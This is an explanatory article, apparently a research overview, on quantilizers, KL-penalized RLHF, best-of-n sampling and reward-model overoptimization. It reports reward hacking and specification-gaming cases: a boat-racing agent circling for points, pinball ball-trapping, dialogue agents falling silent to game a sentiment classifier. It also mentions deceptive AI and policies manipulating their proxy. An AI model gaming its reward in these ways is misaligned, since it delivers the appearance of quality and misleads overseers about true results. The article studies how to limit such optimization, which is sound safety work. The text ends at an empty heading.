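# Quantilizers, KL-regularized RLHF, best-of-n sampling and catastrophic Goodhart

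## What a quantilizer is and what it guarantees

Quantilization is a method for pursuing a goal that an AI system's designers could specify only imperfectly. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring few percent of the options that a trusted source, such as a human expert, might produce, whereas a maximizer picks the single option with the highest score. Two common ways of tuning language models, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and best-of-n sampling, look similar because they also start from a trusted model and shift probability towards high-scoring outputs. How similar they are depends on whether each method limits how much likelier any single output can become, or only an average distance from the trusted model.

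All of these methods address the same problem. Maximizing an imperfect score tends to find the outputs where the score is most wrong. The system optimizes a proxy reward U, the designers want a true utility V, and the proxy's error is X = U − V. An output can have a very high U because it is very good or because X is very large, and a strong enough search will find large errors if they exist. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists some well-known cases. A learning system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

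The problem arises in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores, and then tune the language model so that its answers score well. These scores are the proxy reward. They may match human judgment well on answers like the ones people compared, but nobody has checked them on the strange answers that extensive tuning can produce.

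The reference policy, π₀, is a probability distribution over outputs that serves as the trusted starting point. The quantilizer literature calls it the base distribution. In RLHF, it is the language model before tuning against the reward. For any new policy π, the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is how many times as likely the output y is under π as under π₀.

### The definition

Choose a fraction q between 0 and 1. Rank the outputs by proxy reward and go down the list from the top until the outputs passed have a total probability of q under π₀. The q-quantilizer samples from that top slice, in the same proportions as π₀:

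π_q(y) = π₀(y)/q for outputs inside the slice, and 0 for outputs below it.

If one output straddles the cut, it receives the remaining probability. The quantilizer reproduces the reference policy when q = 1 and, as q approaches 0, becomes a maximizer over the outputs that π₀ can produce.

In the following invented example q is 0.1, and output A is an exploit that the proxy badly overrates.

| Output | Probability under π₀ | Proxy reward U | Error X | True utility V | Probability under the quantilizer | Density ratio |
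|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| B | 0.04 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.40 | 10 |
| C | 0.15 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| D | 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A maximizer always picks A, the exploit, and gets a true utility of −10. The reference policy averages 3.32 and the quantilizer 5.2, even though the quantilizer picks A one time in ten. At q = 0.2 the quantilizer's average rises slightly to 5.6. At q = 0.01 the slice contains only A, so the quantilizer does as badly as the maximizer.

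### The cost bound and why no other policy beats it

No output in the table became more than ten times likelier, and this holds in general: π_q(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q for every y. A bound on harm follows in one line. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E under π_q of c = Σ π_q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π₀(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) × E under π₀ of c.

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, according to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is, so it covers harms that the designers never thought of, provided the reference policy rarely causes them.

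Quantilization also partly answers an old objection to "satisficing" agents, which accept any option above some threshold. A satisficer might well build a maximizer and hand the job over to it, because that is an excellent way to clear the threshold. MIRI points out that this need not be a good way to quantilize. If people in the reference distribution almost never delegate to a maximizer, a quantilizer will seldom do so either.

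Taylor's optimality theorem adds that the quantilizer pays as little as possible for this protection. Consider all policies π that satisfy the condition

E under π of c ≤ (1/q) × E under π₀ of c, for every non-negative cost function c.

Among them, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward.

The proof first shows that a policy π meeting the condition can't make any output more than 1/q times as likely as π₀ does. Suppose π does this for some output y*. Take the cost function that equals 1/π₀(y*) at y* and zero everywhere else. Its expected value is 1 under π₀ and π(y*)/π₀(y*) under π, which is more than 1/q, so π violates the condition. (If π₀ never produces y*, the violation is worse, because a cost placed there adds nothing to the expected cost under π₀, however large it is.) The second step is to maximize expected proxy reward while giving each output y a probability of at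 most π₀(y)/q. The best way is to fill the highest-scoring output up to its limit, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is how a quantilizer is defined.

The theorem can also be stated as a guarantee about true utility. If the error X is never negative and the designers know only that its average under π₀ is at most k, then the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. In Carey's restatement, any other policy with the same largest density ratio does no better than this bound in the worst case. Lowering q raises expected proxy reward but also increases the possible loss in proportion to 1/q, so if U varies little across the plausible outputs, imitating π₀ is the better choice.

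### Where the premises can fail

The guarantee is a multiple of the reference policy's expected cost, so it is weak if that cost is high. If π₀ causes a disaster once in a thousand decisions, the bound allows a 0.001-quantilizer to cause one every time. Taylor suggested using, as the reference policy, a distribution over actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them, which today would probably mean a generative model trained on human behavior. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model to continue as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model may instead continue as somebody who merely believes they are good, which fits the prompt equally well.

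Costs must also be non-negative. They can be arbitrarily large, but hidden benefits cannot cancel hidden harms in the average. Suppose that, through long chains of consequences, half of all ordinary actions secretly do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The reference policy's average hidden effect is zero, so multiplying it by 1/q gives a bound of zero. But a quantilizer whose top slice contains only harmful actions loses 1,000 units every time. Counting only the harms makes the bound valid again, but the reference policy's expected cost is then 500, and a bound of 500/q is too loose to be useful. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor found, noting that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

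Quantilizing repeated decisions separately can weaken the guarantee. If two independent choices are each quantilized at q = 1/8, some pairs of actions become 64 times as likely, whereas the limit is 8 times if the pair is quantilized as a single choice at the same q. When harms add up across decisions, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, but this bound can fail when harm depends on the whole pattern of decisions. In an example of Taylor's, a program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy does each with probability one half. Another computer records every decision as a bit and, after a million minutes, runs the resulting file as a program. Choosing the bits that spell out a dangerous program makes each decision only twice as likely, but it makes the whole sequence 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

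Independent random choices would be very unlikely to produce that sequence, so the example is mostly a reason not to assume that costs add up. But it is relevant to language models because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Quantilizing whole answers at q = 0.5 can at most double the probability of any answer, while quantilizing each token at q = 0.5 could make a particular 200-token answer up to 2^200 times more likely.

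### When quantilization helps against specification gaming

Carey's analysis shows most clearly how much the sign of the error matters. Carey assumes that human demonstrations supply the reference policy and that the proxy overestimates their true utility by at most k on average. Which strategy has the best worst case then depends on what else the designers know about the error.

| What the designers know about the error | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
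|---|---|---|
| The proxy never underestimates, but may overestimate without limit | Quantilizer | Its expected proxy reward − k/q |
| The proxy overestimates by at most c, but may underestimate without limit | Maximizer or imitator, depending on c and k | Highest proxy reward − c, or the demonstrations' average proxy reward − k |
| The error has no limit in either direction | Imitator | The demonstrations' average proxy reward − k |

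In the middle case, an output that the quantilizer has discarded can have a huge benefit that the proxy misses. That benefit can keep the reference policy's average acceptable even when every output in the top slice has the full loss c. The quantilizer then incurs the same loss as the maximizer without getting as much proxy reward. If the proxy can underestimate only by a limited amount, quantilization still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. At q = 0.1, each unit of possible underestimation lowers the guarantee by nine units.

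The bottom row looks like the realistic case for an AI acting with broad autonomy, because its actions could have enormous unforeseen consequences, good or bad. Quantilization offers no guarantee in that case. It is better suited to narrow tasks in which the designers can be fairly confident that the score leaves out harms rather than benefits.

Carey also ran experiments in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley quickly, the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, where a simulated robot has to hop forward, the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, while the true utility subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for running up points. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy the top-scoring fraction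 of human demonstrations. There were 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

Reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three environments and earned low true utility. The quantilizers did better, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01, which copied roughly the 38 best demonstrations, clearly outperformed plain imitation. Larger values of q brought no substantial gain over imitation in Hopper, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and in pinball, the only environment with a theoretical guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. Training may explain part of the shortfall, since a network that copies a few dozen demonstrations only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem.

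### Whether a useful q is a safe one

A more basic worry is that a quantilizer strong enough to be useful may also be dangerous. Suppose the reference policy π₀ solves some hard scientific problem once in a million attempts. The quantilizer then needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably. If π₀ also produces a catastrophic output once in a million attempts, and the proxy rates that output as highly as a real solution, the quantilizer can produce it about half the time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a language model asked for the work of an excellent biologist. If its outputs are filtered hard enough, they may come from a simulated biologist too capable to exist today, or from a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The gain in selection is also modest for the amount of sampling required, since a million samples give about 20 bits of optimization.

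Replies to the essay accept much of this but dispute what it proves. One commenter argued that quantilizers were never supposed to make a generative model safer, and should be compared with systems that optimize without any trusted distribution, on tasks that need only light filtering. The same commenter thought an unsafe training distribution was a bigger danger than the filtering, and suggested that training a second model on the filtered outputs could avoid much of the computation. Another proposed improving the reference policy gradually, by feeding a model's own outputs back into its training, so that no single step needs a small q. The essay's author still worried that a series of small steps could lead from an average human to a dangerous system. Taylor's paper offers another answer, "targeted impact", which asks for low impact only within some restricted domain, but the essay's author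 could not see how the resulting algorithm differed from an ordinary quantilizer.

The objection seems right about tasks far beyond what the reference policy π₀ can do. But if π₀ already succeeds at a task one time in twenty, the bound means that harms become at most twenty times more likely, which may be acceptable if π₀ is very safe.

The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, treats training one as an open problem. But when q is moderate, anyone who can sample from the reference policy can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many outputs and keeping one of the best. Best-of-n sampling does roughly this.

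### Distance from the reference policy

Work on RLHF usually measures how far a model has moved by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(π‖π₀) = E under π of log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. When no output straddles the cut, every output the quantilizer can produce has a density ratio of exactly 1/q, so the average logarithm is log(1/q), which is 2.30 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.61 nats for q = 0.01. A straddling output lowers the average, to 1.75 nats in the example with outputs A to E. The difference is negligible when there are very many outputs and each is improbable.

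The reverse does not hold, because a policy with a small KL divergence from π₀ can still have a very large density ratio. For example, a policy could copy π₀ 90% of the time and produce one particular exploit the other 10%, when π₀ would produce that exploit once in ten billion attempts. This policy makes the exploit about a billion times more likely, but its KL divergence from π₀ is only 1.98 nats. That is less than the KL divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer, which can make the exploit at most ten times more likely.

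## How KL penalties and best-of-n reweight the reference policy

Developers who tune a language model with a KL penalty do not rank its outputs or choose a fraction q. They run reinforcement learning on the proxy reward and subtract β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so training maximizes

J(π) = E under π of U − β KL(π‖π₀).

The larger β is, the more reward a given departure from π₀ must add to raise the objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain which policy maximizes this objective and how to interpret it.

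### The exponential tilt

With β = 0, the best policy always produces the top-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They cite milder forms of it in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where models trained only for reward became repetitive and less fluent. A better reward model would not prevent this, because even with a perfect U, any probability on second-best outputs lowers the expected score. Collapse may not always be a fault, since a system that acts only once should arguably take the best action. But a model that keeps a full distribution lets developers measure its uncertainty.

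With β above zero, the best policy is the exponential tilt:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β) over all outputs. A short proof appears in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). First write both terms of J as one average:

J(π) = −β × E under π of log[π / (π₀ exp(U/β))].

Since π₀ exp(U/β) equals Zπ*, this becomes

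J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum whenever Z is finite. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the same formula holds when developers fix a KL budget instead of a penalty, with β set so that the KL divergence equals the budget.

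In the earlier example with outputs A to E, the 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 1.75 nats and picks the exploit A 10% of the time. A tilt with the same KL divergence has a β of about 1.27 and picks A about 36% of the time. The tilt's average proxy reward is higher, at 7.7 instead of 7.2, but its average true utility is only 0.6 instead of 5.2.

### The tilt as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The tilt π* has the same form, with π₀ as the prior and exp(U/β) as the likelihood. For example, let β = 1 and let U be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts, given that they are inoffensive. Training searches for the network weights that minimize KL(π‖π*). This is variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the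 closest distribution in a manageable family.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing the target distribution (modelling) and producing samples from it (inference) are separate problems. If a chatbot must never curse, the target could be π₀(y)b(y), rescaled to sum to 1, where b(y) is 0 for texts that contain a curse and 1 for all others. (The paper prints the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round.) Inference can then be as simple as discarding any text with a curse and drawing again. A quantilizer also fits this description, since it is the reference policy conditioned on the output being in the top fraction q.

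The modelling step can fail because it uses exp(U/β) as evidence in Bayes' rule even where the reward model is wrong, which makes the posterior wrong too. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which a language model can learn to exploit.

The target can also lack variety even when the reward is correct. For any two outputs a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((U(a) − U(b))/β).

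At β = 0.1, a one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000. If two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds do not change, so a correct answer that π₀ rarely gives remains rare. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) identifies weak penalties and equal rewards as common settings in which the target distribution itself concentrates on few answers.

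Real training may also fail to reach the tilt. Training code cannot sum over every possible answer, so it estimates the KL divergence from samples, token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common estimators, each either subtracted from the reward or added to the training loss. Only one of the four combinations, subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward, gives the correct gradient on average. Adding that same estimate to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty contributes only noise. The version used by GRPO, a popular training algorithm, is also biased and does not optimize J. In experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics problems, the unbiased version gave better results, and two of the biased ones led to instability or collapse.

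According to the RLHF Book's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty, and so did not aim for the tilted reference policy. Newer methods limit drift from the policy that generated the training samples rather than from a fixed reference model.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n requires no further training of the language model. It draws n outputs from π₀ and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. An output y can be selected only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most nπ₀(y), so no density ratio can exceed n. By the same argument as for the quantilizer, the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most n times its expected value under π₀.

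The whole distribution is easy to describe. Let u be an output's rank, meaning the fraction of π₀'s outputs that score no higher. Assume that every output is individually improbable, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under π₀. The winner's rank is below u only if all n draws rank below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density ratio:

π(y)/π₀(y) = n·u^(n−1).

Compared with the reference policy, best-of-n sampling with n = 26 makes the top output 26 times as likely, an output at the 90th percentile about 1.9 times as likely, and anything below roughly the 88th percentile less likely. This density ratio rises smoothly with percentile, whereas a quantilizer's jumps from 0 to 1/q at the cutoff.

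The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the winner's rank. The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Many researchers have treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

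The error comes from drawing the same output more than once. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 26 and outputs with probabilities below one in a million, the error is at most about 0.001 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long answers but can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

### How close best-of-n comes to the tilt

The density ratio n·u^(n−1) equals n·exp((n − 1) log u), so best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt, with log u in place of the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Since log u is at most zero, the density ratio is at most n, so an output that beats all others by a huge margin is upweighted no more than one that beats them narrowly.

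Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models*, place best-of-n and RLHF in a common class of tilts and show that best-of-n is essentially optimal for win rate, the chance of beating a fresh draw from π₀. At a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from π₀, the highest possible win rate is about 96.3%, and best-of-26 comes within a hundredth of a percentage point of that. It does less well on average reward, which also depends on the size of each win. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports the same difference between the two measures.

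Yang and colleagues give conditions under which best-of-n also approaches the tilt on the original reward. They assume that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token scores. If n grows as exp(mδ) for outputs of m tokens, the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

These are strong assumptions, and the required n quickly becomes impractical. At 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer needs about 485 million samples. The result also covers only the average gap per token, so the total gap may not vanish. Still, the two policies were close in the team's numerical tests on randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, and with fewer than ten outputs it stayed below 0.5 nats.

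*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the gap for finite n when the reward lies between −M and M. For a KL budget Δ and n = exp(Δ), the bound contains the factor exp(−Δ/2), which shrinks as Δ grows. But it also contains exp(2M/β), which increases because β falls as Δ grows, so the bound can become too loose to be useful.

### The three methods at the same KL divergence

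A small KL divergence from π₀ only weakly limits how much a policy can change the probability of rare outputs, which matter most for safety. To compare how the methods treat these outputs, suppose the proxy reward has a standard normal distribution under π₀, and set each method's KL divergence from π₀ to about 2.3 nats. The exponential tilt then shifts the normal distribution up by 2.15. The last column covers the top-scoring millionth of π₀'s outputs.

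| Method | Mean proxy reward | Largest density ratio | Density ratio of an output scoring 4 | Probability of the one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.76 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best-of-26 | 1.98 | 26 | 26 | 2.6 in 100,000 |
| Exponential tilt | 2.15 | No limit | About 530 | About 460 in 100,000 |

The tilt earns the most reward because it is by definition the best policy for a given KL divergence. The order changes if the methods are instead held to the same maximum density ratio. With a limit of 10, the quantilizer has a mean reward of 1.76 and best-of-10 has 1.54. No tilt meets the limit when the reward is normally distributed, because any tilt that changes π₀ has an unbounded density ratio. If the reward is bounded, the tilt's density ratio is bounded too, but its maximum can be very large when β is small.

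The KL budget allows worse policies than the tilt. A policy that mostly copies π₀, like the earlier one with a rare exploit, could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to about 20% with the same 2.3 nats. Whether training moves towards such a policy depends on how fast the proxy reward grows in its extreme tail.

### A family that connects the tilt and the quantilizer

The exponential tilt and the quantilizer are the two ends of a single family of optimal policies. The family comes from limiting the Rényi divergence of order α:

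D_α(π‖π₀) = 1/(α − 1) × log(E under π₀ of (π/π₀)^α).

Raising the density ratio to the power α gives large ratios more weight. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the policy with the highest expected reward when D_α may not exceed a limit ε. Its density ratio is proportional to

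(U − t)₊^(1/(α−1)),

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the threshold t makes the divergence exactly ε. The exception is a limit so loose that the policy can put all its probability on the top-scoring outputs.

As α goes to infinity, the exponent k = 1/(α − 1) goes to zero, so outputs above t all get the same weight and those below t get none. This is a quantilizer with q = exp(−ε). As α approaches 1, k grows without limit and the threshold t moves down towards −βk. Up to a constant factor, the weight becomes (1 + U/(βk))^k, which tends to the exponential tilt exp(U/β).

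Limiting a Rényi divergence of order α between 1 (KL) and ∞ (a cap on the probability ratio) gives intermediate behavior. With α = 2, the optimal policy's weight on an output rises linearly with reward above a threshold. For a standard normal reward and a limit of 2.3 nats, this policy has a mean reward of 1.87 and makes an output scoring 4 about 33 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. No policy within that limit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event above about 0.3%, compared with 20% under the same limit on KL.

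The cut-off at t removes only low-scoring outputs. The influence of extreme rewards is limited because the weight grows as a power of the reward rather than exponentially, although Zhang and colleagues credit the cut-off. At any finite α, the density ratio can still grow without limit if the reward does, so only the quantilizer in this family guarantees a maximum ratio.

### When the reference policy only imitates a trusted one

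All of these limits are relative to π₀, which in practice is a model trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a model that imitates people does not ensure staying close to the people themselves. Suppose that a person never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it 1% of the time because of its remaining uncertainty about the person's behavior. The imitator is still a good model of the person by the usual measure, since KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. If a new policy copies the imitator exactly, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero but KL(policy‖person) is infinite.

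Their main theorem shows how an optimizer could exploit this uncertainty. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant, with a slightly longer program, in which the demonstrator behaves identically until some unprecedented event E and maximizes reward afterward. Since E has never happened, past data cannot distinguish the two. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

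Once E happens, an agent can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking with a one-time KL penalty that depends on Δ and does not grow with the length of the episode. Δ is small when the event and the reward function are simple to describe. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

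A limit on density ratios does not remove the problem. If the imitator gives some reward-maximizing behavior probability 2^(−Δ), a quantilizer with q at or below 2^(−Δ) can select it. A larger q keeps the behavior's probability to at most 2^(−Δ)/q, whereas a KL limit too small to let the policy switch entirely to the behavior can still let it become fairly likely.

One experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, as the reference policy. An agent played a teacher talking to a student played by Mixtral, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The setup strictly limited the KL divergence over a whole 256-token episode to 10 or 20 nats. The agents learned to say nothing, because silence tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral. With the 20-nat limit, most of the divergence came from the agent's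 first few turns, after which Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence.

A KL budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred the untuned model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat agents about 85% of the time and to those of the 20-nat agents about 89% of the time. Silence was no less frequent in longer episodes with the same total budget, so a low KL divergence per token is not very reassuring.

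The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple, unhuman behavior with little KL divergence from the original policy. It does not test whether reward-maximizing behavior is generally simple, and the behavior it produced, an unresponsive teacher, is far from catastrophic. The theorem describes an idealized learner that nobody can build.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a human for help. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any limit on KL divergence from the imitator then also holds for the demonstrator, as does a quantilizer's limit on density ratios. Nobody yet knows how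 to approximate such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model.

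## What happens to true quality as optimization increases

The comparison of quantilizers, best-of-n and the tilt at 2.3 nats covered only proxy reward. How much true utility comes with that reward depends on the reward model's errors. Measuring true utility directly is expensive because people would have to judge outputs at many levels of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a second reward model in place of human judges.

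### An experiment with a synthetic judge

This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores stood in for true utility. Gao and colleagues used it to label pairs of answers to the same prompt, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimized GPT-3 language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of RL runs, and shifted the gold scores so that the reference policy averaged zero.

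As optimization increased, the gold reward first rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, these curves fit the results:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- RL: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients that differ between methods and reward models. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α reflects the early gains and β the later losses.

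Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β. For RL it is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about best-of-147, and returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats. Few people would get that far, since 16 nats takes about 24 million samples per answer. An RL run with α = 1 and β = 0.5 would peak at 7.4 nats and return to zero at about 55 nats, which it could reach by training for longer.

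Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They trust the RL formula less at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

An upper bound on gold reward explains its early rise in proportion to d. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that gold reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then limits the average gain of any policy within K nats of the reference to K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). So even with a perfect proxy, average gold reward could grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence.

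### KL divergence as a safeguard

RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain in gold reward, and also to produce the same amount of overoptimization. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL divergence grows only with log n. In RL each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A KL divergence of 10 nats could therefore mean serious overoptimization under one method and very little under the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although RL reached a somewhat higher peak. They also point out that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

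Adding a KL penalty did not help much. At any given KL divergence, the penalized policies had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was apparently all error. The higher proxy reward makes sense if the penalty steers training towards the exponential tilt. For gold reward, the penalty acted like early stopping, making training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, which they mostly left at default values. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

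Best-of-n overoptimized even though it caps density ratios. At n = 60,000 the cap hardly constrains ordinary reward-model errors, and a quantilizer with q = 1/60,000 would be no better protected. Even a tight cap only limits harm and does not guarantee that true quality keeps rising.

Larger proxies lost less gold reward to overoptimization, and the fitted coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, and above that more data improved gold reward. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

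Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%. Log M fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the exact formula is uncertain. Returns to data diminish quickly under both. Their theory suggests that the KL budget should grow with log M, so 500 times as much data would justify only about 6 more nats. They tested best-of-n and the exponential tilt by reweighting samples, without training any policies.

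The synthetic judge is the main limitation of these experiments. The gold model may share some of the proxy's errors, and those errors would go undetected. Gold reward also doesn't measure any gap between the judge's scores and what people want, so true utility could peak earlier than gold reward does.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use an existing classification of the ways this can happen, two of which matter most here.

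Regressional Goodhart is the result of selecting on a noisy score. Suppose true utility V and error X are independent and normally distributed. Then

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

If true utility and error both have a mean of zero and equal variances, an output with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected true utility of 2. If the error has three times the variance, the expected true utility is 1. Proxy reward overstates true utility in both cases, but expected true utility still rises with proxy reward, so regressional Goodhart of this kind can shrink the gains from optimization but cannot reverse them.

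Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization moves outputs away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy would learn to reward length and keep rewarding it when answers were far too long. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward, and so most of the β term, to extremal Goodhart. They attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold reward in the linear term to regressional Goodhart. They did not measure the two effects separately, so these attributions are interpretations of the curves. They also expected their models to be too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates its proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

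Collecting new comparisons during training should reduce the extremal part, because the proxy learns from the outputs the policy now produces. If developers retrain the proxy k times at equal intervals of d, the RL formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd log k. In the RL example above, four rounds would add about 1.9 at the original peak, where a single round gives 1.36. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

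### A race between right and wrong answers

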